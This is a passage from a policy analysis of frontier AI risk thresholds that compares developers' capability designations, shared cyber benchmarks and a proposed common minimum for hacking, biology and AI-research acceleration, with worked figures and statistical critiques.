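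The same assessors should apply both policies, or differences in their judgment could be mistaken for differences between the thresholds. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends that thresholds be specific enough for several evaluators with the same resources to agree on whether a model meets them. The current weapons thresholds would probably fail that test because they don't define "significantly" or "meaningful". Assessors would also need versions of the models that rarely refuse requests, and developers seldom share these with competitors.

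The other remedy is to give every company's models the same outside test. This has begun in cybersecurity, where Irregular's benchmark CyScenarioBench requires a model to complete attacks from beginning to end. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the results and confirmed with Irregular that they are comparable across companies. OpenAI's system cards also report CyScenarioBench results.

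| Model | Developer | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 36.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 29.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 16.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 0% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 0% |

This test is too hard to separate Gemini 3 Pro from Muse Spark, so their scores of zero don't show that they are equally good at hacking. That is why Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks of varying difficulty into a Cyber-ECI. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

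These two models performed about equally on AISI's simulated network. Mythos Preview does better on the wider set of benchmarks, mainly in writing attacks on known flaws, while its advantage in finding new flaws is less clear.

Even a common score has limits as a measure of progress. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the scores for individual domains, including cyber, all rise at the same overall pace as the general index because of how the group scales them. They can reveal a sudden jump by one model, but not whether hacking has improved faster than mathematics over several years.

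### A common minimum for hacking

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues set out to derive common minimum thresholds, a more ambitious goal than a shared test. Every developer would adopt these thresholds and a shared way of measuring them, but any company could still set a stricter threshold of its own.

For misuse, they want thresholds to refer to expected harm. They build on *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which objects to qualitative predictions that use words like "significantly" because they are hard to prove wrong. As in the earlier calculation for a biological attack, expected harm is attempts × chance of success × harm per success. The extra harm from AI is the amount the model adds to this figure, summed over all kinds of attack. One of their ten rows covers ransomware against large companies. They assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI and $4 million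 of harm per success. They also assume that a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add 10 percent more attempts and that 60 percent of these would succeed, which is the share of AISI's simulated attacks that the model finished. The extra harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year.

All ten rows together come to $67.9 billion a year if anybody can use the model through a public interface. Access changes the total enormously:

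| Who can use the model | Extra harm a year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, with the model's weights free to download | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through a public interface | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, through an interface with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users only | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff only | Less than $0.01 billion |

To bring the public figure down to $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5 percent of what public access allows.

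These amounts are illustrative, and Anterola and colleagues say they chose most of the inputs themselves. They started from an outside estimate of $500 billion for the world's annual cybercrime damage, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and set the ten rows to add up to $500 billion. They give no source for the effects of restricting access, and they set the benefit to defenders at zero, although the same models help to find and patch flaws. They assume that a Mythos-level model completes the attack in the ransomware row 60 percent of the time, based on AISI's simulation. Multiplying the chances at each stage gives 8.4 percent, and they leave the sevenfold gap as an open question.

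The proposed minimum does not depend on dollar amounts. A model would meet it by completing AISI's 32-step simulated attack at least some of the time, with a fixed set of tools and a limit of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both did this in April 2026, so both companies would have had to strengthen their safeguards at the same time. Higher levels would cover models that discover flaws on their own and models that break into well-defended targets.

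The minimum is better kept separate from the harm model, which would set it at a different level. On the same assumptions, a model that never finishes the simulation would still add $49.9 billion of harm, nearly all of it from phishing, common malware and other attacks that need little skill. If the limit were $1 billion a year, publicly available models would have passed it well before Mythos Preview.

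The statistical rule should also change. To avoid relying on a single lucky run, Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero. But they chose the Clopper–Pearson interval, whose lower end is above zero after even one success. One success in ten attempts, for example, gives a lower end of about 0.25 percent. Requiring a lower end above 1 percent would do what they intend, since a model would then need two successes in ten attempts.

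The number of attempts also matters. A model that completes a task 5 percent of the time has about a 40 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and more than a 99 percent chance in a hundred. Anterola and colleagues propose fixing the number in advance but don't say what it should be, and two testers who chose different numbers would in effect be using different thresholds.

The rung is lenient as a minimum. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity although it never finished the simulation. By late 2026 the strongest models were far past this rung, so the higher rungs matter more. CyberGym, a set of 1,507 real software flaws, is the proposed test for one of them, but it may already be too easy. Anterola and colleagues cite a top success rate of about 20 percent, while Epoch AI lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 74 percent and suspects the benchmark is essentially saturated.

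A shared minimum would also need someone to enforce it. California's SB 53 penalizes developers for breaking their own frameworks, but it sets no common threshold.

### Why biology has no minimum yet

The same method produced no minimum for biological weapons. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages: planning, acquiring materials, enhancing the agent, preparing it for use, delivering it and avoiding detection. Because the chances of success at each stage multiply, a model that already makes success at planning nearly certain can barely raise the overall chance of success by getting better at planning. Existing tests mostly cover planning and laboratory knowledge. Few cover the stages that are hardest for an amateur, which involve materials, equipment and practical skill.

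A usable test would have to cover the whole chain, be hard enough to tell strong models apart, and be trusted by people outside the company that made it. Anterola and colleagues found no test that meets all three conditions. Anthropic's laboratory trials come closest, but other groups can't repeat them. There is also no record of attacks to check the estimates against, as there is for cybercrime, because sophisticated biological attacks have almost never happened.

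They instead describe the minimum they would set if the evidence existed. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, and a simulation would combine their estimates and their uncertainty. The minimum might apply if a model at least doubled the chance of a successful attack at the 90th percentile of the simulated results. The gains would have to come from acquiring, preparing and delivering the weapon.

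Newer evidence supports their caution. In its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic called its automated biology tests "necessary but not sufficient" and relied on experts and non-experts who tried to get dangerous help from the model. It planned to retire one test, on evading the screening of DNA orders, because it doubted that the results were good evidence of whether the designs would work.

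The card also contains a warning for anyone who wants to use a shared test as a link. Anthropic had updated its version of the virology troubleshooting test, which several companies use, and published scores from both versions:

| Model | Older version | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

The two models swap ranks. Anthropic considers the differences too small to matter, and they probably are. But two companies that ran the same test with different settings could disagree about which model was ahead, so a common test also needs a standard way of running it.

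### Five times the baseline pace of research

For AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose a test based on the speed of progress. A developer's model would cross the common threshold if progress had run at five times the baseline rate or more over a period of at least three months. They measure progress in index points, comparing the latest record-setting model from a company with an earlier one:

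*r* = (*C*<sub>new</sub> − *C*<sub>old</sub>) / (*t*<sub>new</sub> − *t*<sub>old</sub>)

A company crosses the threshold when *r* / *r*<sub>0</sub> ≥ 5, where *r*<sub>0</sub> is its rate over a fixed past period. The period has to stay fixed because *r*<sub>0</sub> would otherwise rise as the company sped up, and a steadily quickening pace might never trigger the test.

Their figures for Claude Mythos Preview, mentioned earlier, come from this test. Claude Opus 4.6 had come out only 61 days before Mythos Preview, less than three months, so they went back one more model, to Claude Opus 4.5.

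| | Earlier model | Later model | Days | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Claude 3 Opus, 122 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 138 | 357 | 16.4 |
| Test | Claude Opus 4.5, 145 | Claude Mythos Preview, 161 | 134 | 43.6 |

Both rows show a gain of 16 points, which took 357 days the first time and 134 the second. The ratio is about 2.7, so Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold, which would have required a score of about 175. The ratio rises to 3.3 if we ignore the three-month rule and measure from Opus 4.6, but that is still too low.

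The result depends heavily on which years are used as the baseline. Anterola and colleagues suggest either 2018 to 2024 or 2024 alone, and their calculation for Anthropic starts in 2024. Ho and colleagues found that the best models across the industry improved by 0.352 units a year on their scale before April 2024 and by 0.689 afterwards, nearly twice as fast. If Anthropic's models sped up by the same factor, a baseline from before April 2024 would be about 8.4 points a year. The ratio for Mythos Preview would then be about 5.2, and the model would have crossed the threshold. This estimate is rough because it applies an industry-wide change to one company.

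Release dates affect the ratio too. If Anthropic had delayed Mythos Preview by six weeks, the 16-point gain would have taken 176 days and the ratio would have been 2.0. Anterola and colleagues recognize that a company could use a delay to stay below the threshold, and suggest outside audits as a remedy.

These scores come from Anthropic's own version of the index. Anthropic wrote in its Mythos Preview card that this version uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and that its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. Few of those benchmarks were hard enough for Mythos Preview, so the model's score was especially uncertain. Anthropic also compared later and earlier trends and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where it split the data.

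A more basic difficulty is that the test captures a model's effect on research only after a delay. The speed at which Anthropic built Mythos Preview reflects help from earlier models, and Mythos Preview's own effect would appear only in the speed at which its successors were built. The company may therefore have been using a model for months before its contribution shows up in the index. Anterola and colleagues accept this delay in exchange for a conservative minimum.

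A faster rate of progress also doesn't show what caused it. A company that bought far more computer chips could pass the test with no help from AI. Anthropic interviewed the people involved in the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview and attributed those gains to human research, but it could not publish the details. Its staff reported that the model made them about four times as productive, which Anthropic estimated would less than double the overall pace of progress. Anterola and colleagues reply that faster progress might justify extra safety measures whatever its cause, because other risks would arrive sooner. That is a fair argument for acting on the rate, but it turns a threshold for automated research into one for progress in general.

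Short series also produce false alarms. Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test a method for detecting when the pace doubles. It usually detected a doubling within two or three months, but it also falsely detected an acceleration 38 percent of the time on average when the pace had not changed. A fivefold threshold should produce fewer false alarms, but would miss smaller accelerations.

### What a label adds to a score

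If common tests put every company's models on one scale, there would be little reason to build a progress index from designations. Anyone with the scores could work out the labels, which show only whether a score falls above or below a threshold. With a threshold of 10 percent on CyScenarioBench, Claude Opus 4.8 at 16.6 percent and Claude Mythos 5 at 36.7 percent would get the same label. With a threshold of 35 percent, only Mythos 5 would be above it, and Mythos Preview at 29.2 percent would get the same label as models that scored zero.

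A designation adds information to a common test's result only when the developer knew more than the test showed, as sometimes happens. For example, OpenAI's finding about Astra relied on experiments with real browsers and operating systems, and the gains that Anthropic attributed to human research rest on details that outsiders can't see. If a developer publishes such evidence, an index builder should use it directly, but otherwise the designation may be the only public sign that it exists.

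Common scores would also let designations show how cautious each company is, rather than how capable its models are. In the example of developers A and B, suppose an outside test supported the second account. A's threshold would then lie between 98 and 104 and B's between 119 and 125, so B would act at a score about 20 points higher than A. That gap could come from a higher threshold or from a more demanding evidence rule, and the labels would not show which.

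Developers still need thresholds. They cannot tell from an ECI score of 161 whether to add a safeguard unless they also know what level of ability requires one. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that a model's abilities are easier to evaluate than its risk and are therefore a useful basis for such decisions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) lists "measurable red lines" among the uses of better risk estimates.
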